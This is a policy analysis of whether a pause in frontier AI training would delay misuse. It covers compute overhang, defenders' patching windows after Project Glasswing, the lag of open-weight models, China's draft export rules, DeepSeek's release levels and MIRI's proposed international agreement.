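During a pause in training, factories would keep producing chips, and researchers would keep finding better methods in small experiments. When the pause ended, the leading companies could use all of this at once. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* calls this an overhang, meaning that companies could quickly make their systems much more capable if allowed to. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) includes it among the ways a pause could backfire.

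A commenter on the August 2023 post *Against “argument from overhang risk”* estimated how large the jump might be after a three-year pause. With three new generations of chips, each four times better than the last, the same money would buy 64 times as much computing. Equal gains from better methods would raise the effective increase to 4,096 times. If the amount companies were willing to spend also doubled each year, the first training run after the pause would effectively be about 32,000 times larger than the last one before it.

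The figure for chips is much too high. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows less than threefold in three years. But methods may improve faster than the commenter assumed. If they improve tenfold each year, the total gain is still about 23,000-fold, and if they improve threefold each year, it is about 600-fold.

Even so, most of this growth would have happened without a pause. An overhang brings the leading developers back towards where they would have been, so it can cancel some of the delay but would not by itself make a dangerous model arrive sooner than if there had been no pause. People who worry about losing control of AI also object that a sudden jump leaves less time to study each new level of capability, but for misuse, when a dangerous model arrives matters most.

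To account for the overhang, let f be the share of the missed progress that the leaders recover as soon as they restart. In both formulas, D then becomes the larger of D(1 − f) and D − x. In the worked example, recovering a quarter of the missed progress reduces D from 12 months to 9, and recovering half or more reduces it to 6. The delay to a downloadable model doesn't change if open-weight developers keep a pace of 0.5 or more, because their delay was already six months or less. At a pace of 0.25, it falls from 12 months to as little as 6, so the overhang shortens the delay most where the pause would otherwise have worked best.

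Gan's equations suggest that the leaders would make up only part of the lost time. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a company that paused for a year would restart with four times as much. In the equations, that only doubles the speed of research, so six months of normal progress would take 3.3 months. The closed model would arrive 9.3 months late instead of 12. After a two-year pause, the same progress would take 1.7 months.

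#### Why the jump might be smaller

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* replies that a pause would also reduce demand for the inputs to AI progress. Companies would buy fewer chips, chipmakers would invest less in new designs, and fewer people would enter the field. Many steps also have to happen in order, so even a company with plenty of chips could not do three years of work in a few weeks.

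The point about demand is weak for a pause that covers only training because companies would still need chips to serve their customers, as commenters on the post pointed out. AI Futures Project proposes one version of a pause that would even require companies to use all their computing power for outside customers. Companies would keep earning money and could keep buying chips. The group also warns that companies might prepare training data in advance, and that people would keep finding cheaper ways to run models.

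The point about the order of steps is stronger. AI Impacts notes that a 10^28 FLOP run would go better if the company had done a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier. Companies also learn from their customers and use each model to help build the next. The post concludes that the recovery would be somewhere between full and none, but that nobody knows where.

There is little historical evidence for a large jump in progress after a pause. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes a search of several hundred graphs of technical progress for cases where an outside cause stopped growth and growth then rapidly returned to its old trend. AI Impacts answers the title's question with a plain no. But a reader objected that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone trains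 a frontier model.

#### How the pause ends

The jump also depends on the rules for starting again. A government could raise a limit on training gradually instead of removing it in one day. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that a company restarting after a year could use an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to repeat the progress it would have made at full speed. A regulator could therefore cap the share spent on capability research without adding to the delay from the pause. The philosopher Toby Ord told Wiblin in an interview that he prefers a moratorium to a pause, because "pause" implies that development will resume automatically, while a moratorium continues until society decides to end it.

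Long international agreements would leave the most computing power unused. AI Futures Project calls it "dry tinder" that could fuel very fast progress if an agreement collapsed, and has proposed that the countries involved be able to destroy each other's chips. It considers this less important for a short American pause. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group propose that factories switch from chips that can train frontier models to chips that can only run approved ones. Countries would gradually retire the older chips, leaving much less hardware to restart with. The group thinks such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

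## Would the extra months help defenders?

Extra months would help defenders who have repairs to finish, as most did in 2026. But if only the leading companies paused, defenders could also lose their advance warning, because downloadable models might reach the next dangerous capability as early as closed ones. In biology, a few months would make much less difference, because most defences take years to build.

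### How defenders use the lag

The preparation window is the time between when a capability appears in closed models and when it appears in downloadable ones. During the window, a developer can offer the capability to selected defenders while attackers have nothing as good that they can run freely. Everyone else also gets advance warning. According to AISI, the jump in closed models' hacking ability in April 2026 prompted international warnings, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to improve their basic security.

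Selected defenders had access to Claude Mythos Preview for less than five months before anyone could download a model that came close to it on one hacking benchmark. Anthropic announced the defenders' access on 7 April, and the downloadable model, GLM-5.3, was available by late August.

People disagree about how much to rely on such windows. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang want to keep AI that could be misused to cause a catastrophe away from malicious people indefinitely. Their nonproliferation plan would track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and build safeguards into models.

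In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts that AI could make terrible attacks easier and that nobody can yet reliably prevent them. But she thinks controls on access will fail in the long run. Governments can keep track of who is building the best model at any moment because it needs enormous computing power, while a fixed capability, such as helping a beginner attack a power grid, gets cheaper every year after someone first achieves it.

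She imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would at first watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. Estimates of catch-up progress, which range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, support her on this point.

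Toner would treat the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could use it to help power and water companies improve their security, plan for recovery from large cyberattacks, screen DNA orders and stockpile protective equipment. She offers these only as examples, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

Her buffer can be lengthened either by delaying the date when a capability becomes widely available or by forecasting the capability better, so that preparation starts before any model has it. She finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to hold back open releases for a year or two while defenders prepare, which is close to her own view. But she warns that progress may be too fast for any of this to work, or that someone may find a way to make models already in circulation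 much better at hacking.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in August 2026 that if closed models are safe and open-weight ones are not, the closed models will have about six months to "warn us, prepare for the danger, and chart a strategy." But he was writing about AI that escapes human control, and he expects much less preparation against criminals. He thinks the public resents paying to prevent a disaster but demands action after a small one.

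The response to Mythos Preview suggests he is too pessimistic about preparation. TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* describes a $5 billion project, involving 20,000 engineers, to find and repair flaws in open-source software. Red Hat and IBM announced it in May, before any comparable model was available to download. They may have had other reasons, since reports of flaws were already rising. Still, companies are probably more willing to spend money in response to a working closed model than to a forecast.

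### How a one-sided pause reduces the warning

In the worked example, the pause lasts 12 months, open-weight models lag closed ones by six months, and closed models would reach the threshold in six months without a pause. If open-weight developers work at half pace once they have caught up, closed and downloadable models both cross the threshold in month 18. Defenders then have 18 months from today, instead of 12, before downloadable models cross it, but they lose the six months they would have had to prepare after closed models crossed it.

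The window loses each month by which the pause delays closed models without also delaying open-weight ones:

window = L − (D − delay to the downloadable model),

where L is the lag and D is the length of the pause. A negative result means that the downloadable model comes first. The table shows how the result depends on the pace that open-weight developers keep up alone.

| Case | Closed model arrives in month | Downloadable model arrives in month | Preparation window |
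|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 6 | 12 | 6 months |
| Pause, followers at 0.8 of their pace | 18 | 13.5 | None; the downloadable model is 4.5 months earlier |
| Pause, followers at 0.5 | 18 | 18 | None |
| Pause, followers at 0.25 | 18 | 24 | 6 months |

At a pace of 0.8, defenders gain six weeks in total but lose their whole head start on attackers. Both could download the dangerous model on the same day, but an attacker needs only one flaw, while defenders have to fix all the important ones and get people to install the updates.

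A short pause could be worse still. Suppose the leaders stop for three months and open-weight developers stay three months closer to them afterward. The closed model then arrives in month 9 instead of month 6, while the downloadable one still arrives in month 12. Defenders would have three months between the two releases instead of six.

The main reply is that the total time from today matters more than the window. Defenders would keep the closed models they already have, and they don't need the next model to prepare for it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) advises organisations to tighten their networks' default settings, require a second proof of identity at login and keep detailed logs. These measures make attacks harder whichever flaw the attacker uses, and organisations can start on them at any time.

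Foresight helps much less with finding particular flaws. Programmers had suspected for 22 years that an attack like October's on PHP might be possible. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that researchers at Calif found the flaws only in August 2026, with help from an AI model and a person choosing where to look. If the next dangerous capability is finding flaws that today's models miss, defenders will probably need a model with that capability to find them before attackers do.

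Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on whether defenders know of too few flaws to fix or have too little time to fix them. Evidence from 2026 strongly suggests that they have too little time.

### Finding flaws was faster than repairing them

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 companies and other organisations access to Mythos Preview while keeping it from the public. By 22 May, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated serious. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws of all kinds in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

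Open-source software was harder to repair. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 projects, many of which depend on a few volunteers. By late May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design repairs. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) cites a calculation by the security company Tuskira that the programme verified about 25 flaws a day, compared with about 1.5 credited repairs a day.

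The backlog was larger by autumn. Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software on 2 November. It had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had released fixes for 629, or about 12%. In the security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), however, Patrick Garrity counts 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September.

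KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains the difference. VulnCheck counts only entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while Anthropic's total includes every fix it knows maintainers have released, whether or not they answered its report. Anthropic's higher number is the better guide to how much safer the software is. Neither number includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco found and fixed in their own products, so the full benefit of Glasswing is unknown and probably much greater.

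In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) distrusts the figures. He finds it odd that so few flaws had fixes, criticises Anthropic for withholding the details, and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Some reports were also wrong or trivial. By November, maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic, rejecting 19 and rating the other six as low severity. Checking them took time that the maintainers could have spent on real flaws.

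Companies that own the code can move much faster. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to fix over 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. This suggests that the main shortage was of people who could check reports and change code, which a stronger model would not automatically have solved. In October, Anthropic said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

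A later OpenAI project suggests roughly how long such a backlog takes to clear. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran an unreleased model on Linux for ten days in October, at a cost of about $1.2 million. The model produced 948 working attacks that give an ordinary account full control of a computer. In the same ten days, other contributors fixed more than 100 flaws that allow this kind of attack. At that rate, fixing 948 would take about three months, assuming each attack used a different flaw and no new ones turned up.

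Three months is within the one to six months that a year's pause might add. But a training pause would not require anyone to use that time to fix flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company plans to gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed. This work would make the extra months much more valuable, but it could begin without a pause.

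### How long do repairs take to reach users?

A fix protects nobody until people install it. Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between a private report of a flaw to a maintainer and a working fix inside a large company. A Red Hat executive told TechTarget that the 500 largest American companies take over 40 days on average to install a fix for a critical flaw. Both estimates come from companies that sell security products or software, but October's events make them believable.

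Calif found the PHP flaws in August, and the official fix came out on 21 October. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* followed 87,865 websites that had not shown a fixed version the next day:

| Who installs updates | Fixed after two days | Fixed after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting company, on five selected networks | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| Owner of each server, on four cloud networks | 12.5% | 22.7% |

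The figures rely on the version each website reports, and some Linux systems install a fix without changing the version number. IPinfo tried to exclude these systems, so they are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

More than half of the cloud owners who updated within two weeks did so in the first two days. Most of the rest were already running old software before the flaw became public. A few more months might not help these owners at all. Automatic updates would protect them better than any delay a pause is likely to achieve.

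Other counts also show that many systems stay vulnerable after a fix is released. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* reports that almost a week after the fix, the scanning company Censys still saw 32.5 million PHP services running vulnerable versions. Most ran PHP 7.4, which received its last official update four years ago. Hacktron cites Wiz's finding that the number of exposed machines fell by about 67% in the first week, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one.

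Sometimes a finished fix is slow to reach users. The Linux developers repaired a serious networking flaw in mid-October, but Ubuntu and Red Hat still listed their versions as vulnerable on 31 October. In other cases, users ignore the update. Plex had fixed the flaws in its media server more than two months before attackers started exploiting them in October.

A delay of one to six months would give organisations that do install patches time for roughly one to four more rounds of patching, at 40 days each, and time to test the patches properly. According to IPinfo, the US Director of National Intelligence said in November that patching had kept some systems from restarting during an outage at the National Security Agency.

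### Did responders keep up in October?

Many companies that help victims of cyberattacks could not keep up in October. Most of the 16 security, technology and insurance firms that Reuters surveyed reported sharp increases in breaches, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*. On 29 October alone, the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had between January and June. In October, Cisco handled more than twice its average number of incidents for 2026, and Kroll's total was 72% higher than in October 2025.

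Three firms' reports were less alarming. Rapid7 had 41% more incidents than a year earlier, but the number of severe ones had not risen. Sophos and Huntress saw no increase in incidents, although Sophos billed 23% more hours. The surge was therefore real for many responders but uneven, and much of it may have been minor intrusions. Lambert takes the strain as a sign that the system is working, because more people and money are going into repairs.

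Extra months would let these firms hire and train staff. But many of the attackers that autumn used cheap models well below the frontier, so a pause could have spared the responders only if it had begun long before October. A pause might still help them prepare for stronger models.

### Why months matter less in biology

In biology, the slow part is building the defences. Toner suggests vaccines that work against many strains of flu, drugs that work against many viruses, factories that can quickly increase production, and better systems for detecting outbreaks. Most of these take years. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, took most of a year to reach the public, and scientists have worked on a universal flu vaccine for decades.

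If a government needed five years to build enough vaccine capacity, a six-month delay would provide a tenth of that time. Screening DNA orders and stockpiling masks could go faster because both rely on existing technology. A few extra months might therefore be enough to finish a screening or stockpiling programme already under way, but they would do little for one that had no money or legal authority.

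For known pathogens, defenders should already have started preparing. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had begun for models that help beginners create these pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were close to this ability. If open-weight models reach that level by about April 2027, the latest date that the lag in other fields suggests, defenders will have had about two years of warning, mostly from forecasts. A training pause would add little to that warning, because Anthropic judges that a closed model has already crossed the threshold.

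A pause could still give defenders time to prepare for new kinds of biological weapons, but vaccine programmes are slow, so it would have to be long or begin years before models reach the threshold. Repeated pauses could also add up if each one slowed open-weight developers too.

Losing the preparation window would probably hurt defenders less against biological attacks than against hacking. Masks, outbreak detection and broad antiviral drugs are useful whichever model an attacker has, and health agencies can prepare them without a dangerous model. But Alexander concedes in Astral Codex Ten that bioterrorism is so rare that there might be no small attack to alarm governments before a very large one. Tests of closed models could then be the only concrete warning, and under a one-sided pause the first model to fail such tests might already be available to download.

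## What if the pause also covered open-weight releases?

A pause would delay misuse longer if it covered open-weight developers as well as the leading companies. If developers in both the United States and China stopped training for a year, the first dangerous model that anyone can download would arrive six to twelve months later, compared with one to six months if only the leading companies stopped. No agreement to do this existed in December 2026. China had drafted export rules that would allow most open-weight releases, and several Chinese developers had chosen to withhold model weights or hacking capabilities.

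### Which part of the delay each measure changes

In the worked example, closed models cross the danger threshold in month 6 and open-weight models in month 12. Each kind of wider pause changes a different part of that calculation.

A release pause changes the lag, L. Training continues, so closed models still cross the threshold in month 6, but nobody may publish new weights. Since the first dangerous open-weight model isn't due until month 12, a one-year release pause starting today would delay nothing. A two-year pause would delay that model by 12 months. Defenders would then have 18 months instead of six between the closed model and the downloadable one, whereas a training pause by the leading companies tends to shrink that window. When the release pause ended, though, developers could publish everything they had withheld at once.

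If one country restricted open-weight releases, the lag would grow only to that of the best open-weight developer elsewhere. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an American rule would hardly change the lag. A Chinese rule would have a larger effect. By Raschka's measurements, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when it came out, and Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind. Without Chinese releases, the lag would grow by 111 days. It might grow further, because some American developers train their models on the outputs of Chinese ones.

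If tighter chip controls slowed open-weight developers to 80% of their current pace, the 12 months of progress between them and the threshold would take 15 months, even without a pause by the leading companies. If those companies did pause, tighter controls would also lower s, the pace open-weight developers can sustain on their own. Lowering s from 0.8 to 0.5 would raise the delay from 1.5 months to six. Only new controls would add delay, because today's lag already reflects the existing ones.

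An agreement between the United States and China could reduce s to zero, but the result depends on its terms. If every developer stops at its current level, both dates move back by the full 12 months and the lag stays at six. If the agreement only sets a ceiling at the present frontier, open-weight developers catch up by month 6 and then wait. All developers resume from the same level in month 12 and cross the threshold in month 18, so the delay is six months and defenders get no advance warning.

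A treaty that also limits research would slow algorithmic progress, which would make little difference in a one-year pause but a large difference in a ten-year pause.

| Measure | What it changes | Delay to a downloadable model (months) | Main leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release rule in the US only | The lag, slightly | About 0 | Chinese developers publish as before |
| Release rule in China only | The lag | Just under 4 | Developers in other countries |
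| Worldwide release pause for two years | The lag | 12 | Access sold online; stolen weights |
| Chip controls that slow followers by a fifth | Their pace | 3 | Smuggled or rented chips; better methods |
| US–China training pause for a year | Their pace, which falls to zero | 6 to 12 | Secret training; further training of released models |
| Treaty that also limits research | How fast compute needs fall | As long as the treaty holds | Secret research |

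### What Chinese developers have held back

In August, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, which lengthened the lag for that one model. Z.ai used the time to test and strengthen its safeguards. It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and claimed that its GLM models had already found more than 2,400. Two weeks is much shorter than the three to five months a fix can take to reach a large company. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model after release, according to Axios.

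Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model in the autumn without its weights. Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world, but this did not lengthen the general lag between open-weight models and the frontier, because Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and that model was closer to the frontier than its predecessor had been.

Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' offensive hacking skills before publishing the weights. This may have lengthened the lag in hacking. In early December, the most useful downloadable model for an attacker still seemed to be GLM-5.3, released in August. If every new open-weight model is weaker at attacking than GLM-5.3, the hacking lag grows by a month each month, whatever happens to general ability. The effect could disappear if a single developer releases a model without reducing these skills,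 or if someone retrains one of the weakened models. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training is a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, but that no method eliminates the risk.

Each of these developers acted voluntarily and under some pressure from Beijing. In July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, including a possible ban on publishing them. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, notes that nine days later President Xi Jinping urged developers to embrace open source and, in the same speech, called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

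### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek went further in December by publishing a policy on when it would withhold weights. A year earlier, it had released its v3.2 model without publishing any safety test results. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* called this extremely irresponsible if DeepSeek had not run any tests.

Under the new policy, DeepSeek will assess each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of human control. Inc. Russia describes three levels:

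- **L1** models are weaker than the best open-weight models in the area. DeepSeek can publish them after its standard checks.
- **L2** models match or beat the best open-weight models but are weaker than the leading closed ones. They need a further risk assessment and the approval of an internal ethics committee, and DeepSeek may publish them in stages.
- **L3** models match or beat the leading closed models in at least one area. DeepSeek will publish the weights only if it can show a sufficient margin of safety. Otherwise it may delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities.

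The levels compare a model with its competitors rather than with a fixed danger threshold. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking, so a DeepSeek model of the same strength would have been L2 at most. The committee could have approved it. If closed models cross a danger threshold and keep improving, an open-weight model that crosses it half a year later is only L2. Once any developer has published a dangerous model, DeepSeek can publish a slightly weaker one as L1.

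The same policy would be much stricter during a pause by the leading companies. The closed frontier would stand still, open-weight models would reach it within months, and every further improvement in a dangerous area would then be L3. If Moonshot and Z.ai adopted similar rules and kept to them, a training pause by American companies would also lead open-weight developers to withhold the weights of their first models to pass the frontier. Without such rules, a one-sided pause does worst at that point. But DeepSeek judges its own models and can change the policy. It also decides separately whether to sell access to a model whose weights it withholds, and that access may be all an attacker needs.

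### What China's draft export rules would cover

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three concern AI. Of these, six would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

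The bans cover AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and they refer to attacks on critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems. AI that helps find software flaws would need a licence rather than be banned, since defenders use it too. The law firm thinks it may matter whether a system is designed specifically or mainly for a sensitive use. A general model that happens to be good at hacking, such as GLM-5.3, could therefore fall outside the bans.

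A separate licence requirement covers the core technology of large models, including their weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model needs a licence if it meets any one of three conditions: at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on some measure. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached the compute threshold, and the largest used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Four, including Kimi K3, had more than two trillion parameters. GLM-5.3, with 753 billion, would need a licence only because of its ranking, and the draft doesn't specify which ranking counts.

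Open-weight releases would be easier to license. In a question-and-answer statement reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the Commerce Ministry says it would license open-source releases automatically, almost as soon as a company applied. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and so would access sold through an API (the connection that lets a customer's software use a model on the developer's servers), even if the model itself were restricted. The controls would therefore not affect an attacker who pays DeepSeek for access. The hacking program ARTEX also seems to be exempt, because it is already public.

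Only a temporary registration requirement took effect immediately, and it hasn't slowed releases much. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open-source releases, according to a state broadcaster's social media account cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. ChinaTalk points out that the draft could speed up releases for a while, because anything a company publishes before the final rules will already count as public.

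The ministry says preventing misuse is a main purpose of the rules, but many of the items have little to do with misuse. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that clusters of 10,000 chips and software for combining different makers' chips carry no misuse risk, and that the rules look more like a tool of control and leverage. Beijing could later slow or stop releases by withdrawing the automatic licences. Thorbecke reads the draft similarly in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*.

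The draft matters for misuse because it would give China the legal means to impose a release pause quickly, though it doesn't itself lengthen the lag or change who may download a model. Such a pause would have to stop publication altogether, since a file that anyone in China can download will soon be available abroad. Prohibiting misuse in the licence doesn't work either. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although their licence prohibited it.

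### The American argument over open weights

The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain frontier models reportedly excludes open-weight ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). This exclusion is odd because a developer can still fix a closed model if testers find a problem after release, whereas testing an open-weight model is not much use unless it happens before release. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only after anyone could download it.

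In July, American officials were considering much harsher measures aimed specifically at Chinese models. Tech Policy Press reports that officials suggested they would restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and over 230 other companies and organisations responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They argue that open weights increase competition, lower costs and let customers keep control of their data and systems. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of the weights after release.

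In its statement, Anthropic agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His example is biology, where an attacker might quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years. He wants to settle such questions by testing models before release, with the same tests for open and closed models and an exemption for weaker ones. He admits this would work only if China took part, which he thinks is possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons.

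Tech Policy Press similarly calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but sees no reason to exempt them from requirements to reduce risk. The European Union already has a version of this approach. According to Özcan and colleagues, its voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt safety measures before release. Because developers can hardly monitor open-weight models afterwards, the code puts more emphasis on safeguards and documentation beforehand.

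Mandatory testing would work as a release pause for dangerous models only. It would delay a harmless model only for as long as the test takes, but it could hold back a dangerous one indefinitely. That makes it a better way to reduce misuse than a pause with a fixed end date. An American testing law would still leave open-weight models about as far behind the frontier as they are now, because Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek could publish from China.

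An American ban on using Chinese models would do even less, because attackers would ignore it.

### What can export controls reach?

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that governments can still reduce these risks by applying export controls at the right chokepoints. Published weights are not one of them, because no company controls who downloads them.

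Khawam describes how quickly a government can act against a closed model. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. A similar order to Z.ai could not have shut off GLM-5.2, the open-weight model it released that month.

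That leaves chips, access to closed models, and the developer before it publishes. The US government has direct power over the first two. CNAS reports that remote access lets Chinese companies use chips they could not import, and on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on it. If the rule works, it would close one of the largest gaps in the chip controls. Its effect on released models would take months to appear, since developers have already trained the next ones. Limits on access to closed models would make distillation harder, which might delay followers by some months without stopping them.

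Only China has direct power over most developers of the leading open-weight models. US export controls on model weights would mainly affect companies whose open-weight models are further behind. Just Security also objects that such controls would end open access by requiring developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse within the US. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends abandoning controls of this kind and relying more on the firms that provide access to models. Those firms can monitor their own servers for misuse, but an attacker can avoid them by running a private copy.

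### Why MIRI would limit research as well as compute

The most detailed plan for a worldwide halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI published in November 2025. MIRI's main aim is to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans, though it lists misuse among the dangers. Under the plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that would limit the scale of training and certain kinds of research.

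The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Developers could do runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under supervision. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

These limits would stop open-weight developers immediately, unlike a cap at frontier scale. Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, nearly six times the proposed maximum. The separate limit on post-training would also restrict developers who improve a model without training a new base model, as Z.ai did when it made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking.

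But a fixed compute limit weakens as training methods improve. The table shows when a developer could train the equivalent of Kimi K2.5 within MIRI's limit, using the earlier formula t = ln R / ln g, where R is 5.8 and g is the yearly gain in efficiency.

| Efficiency gain per year | Months until a model like Kimi K2.5 fits under the limit |
|---|---|
| 60 times | 5 |
| 10 times | 9 |
| 3 times | 19 |
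| 1.5 times | 52 |

Small clusters, which no inspector would be watching, have the same problem. Sixteen H100s running at full speed for a year could perform about 5 × 10^23 operations, half of what the agreement allows. If training became ten times more efficient over a year, the same chips could then match what takes 5 × 10^24 operations today, almost enough to train another Kimi K2.5.

MIRI could respond by lowering the limits every year, but inspectors would then have to track ever smaller groups of chips. The alternative is to slow the research that makes training more efficient. MIRI therefore proposes to ban work that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, for example by finding new ways to spread training over many small clusters. The bottom row of the table shows what successful research limits might achieve. Its gain of 1.5 times a year is only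 an illustration, since nobody has tried such a ban.

Barnett's study of past innovations gives reason to doubt that compute limits alone would slow research enough. A few people with a small server could continue much of the banned work, so a ban would also have to cover what researchers do and publish.

This ban would interfere with ordinary science far more than the other measures. Better training methods also make harmless models cheaper, and researchers often can't tell in advance how an idea will be used. The ban is hard to justify on misuse grounds alone while the main threat is hacking of the kind seen in 2026. It makes more sense for someone who expects a model to help kill millions of people, or who shares MIRI's fear of losing control of AI altogether. MIRI acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will for its proposed agreement.

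### Could anyone check, and what would go secret?

A release pause is the easiest of the measures to verify because publishing weights is a public act. If Moonshot put a new model on Hugging Face, outsiders could see it without inspecting a data centre. An anonymous leak would be harder to trace, and a developer could evade the rule by leaking its own model and claiming it was stolen.

Secret training is much harder to detect, and under a training pause both governments would suspect each other of it. Criminals would gain little from a model that a government keeps to itself, but that government's own hackers could use it. MIRI relies on tracking chips to deal with secret training, and large clusters would be easier to track than 16 chips in an office.

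Critics also worry that wider controls would make AI development more secretive. Outsiders can test an open-weight model on their own machines without permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. DeepSeek acknowledges in its policy that open weights are valuable for independent safety checks. If it withholds its strongest models, outsiders will know less about what those models can do. Amodei thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to China's army and its Ministry of State Security.

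Governments could replace some of the lost openness by requiring developers to admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic has promised to do. That would work for a release rule in a country where evaluators can report freely. It would work less well for a research ban, which inherently limits what scientists can tell each other.

### Who would lose access?

A release pause would give more power to the few companies that run the best models, which would affect governments as well as businesses. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, 50 of which develop language models. Of the 40 that disclose how they do this, 19 build on an existing open-weight model, 17 start from scratch and four do both, so more than half depend on weights that someone else has published. In India, for example, some companies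 rely on DeepSeek and Alibaba models, and Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, expects China's draft export controls to make their plans less certain.

If only the United States restricted releases, such countries would probably turn to Chinese models, as Just Security argues. If only China did, they would depend more on paid access to Chinese models, which Beijing's draft doesn't restrict, or on weaker models from elsewhere. Companies could also lose the savings that open-weight models offer. The bank Revolut, for example, cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*.

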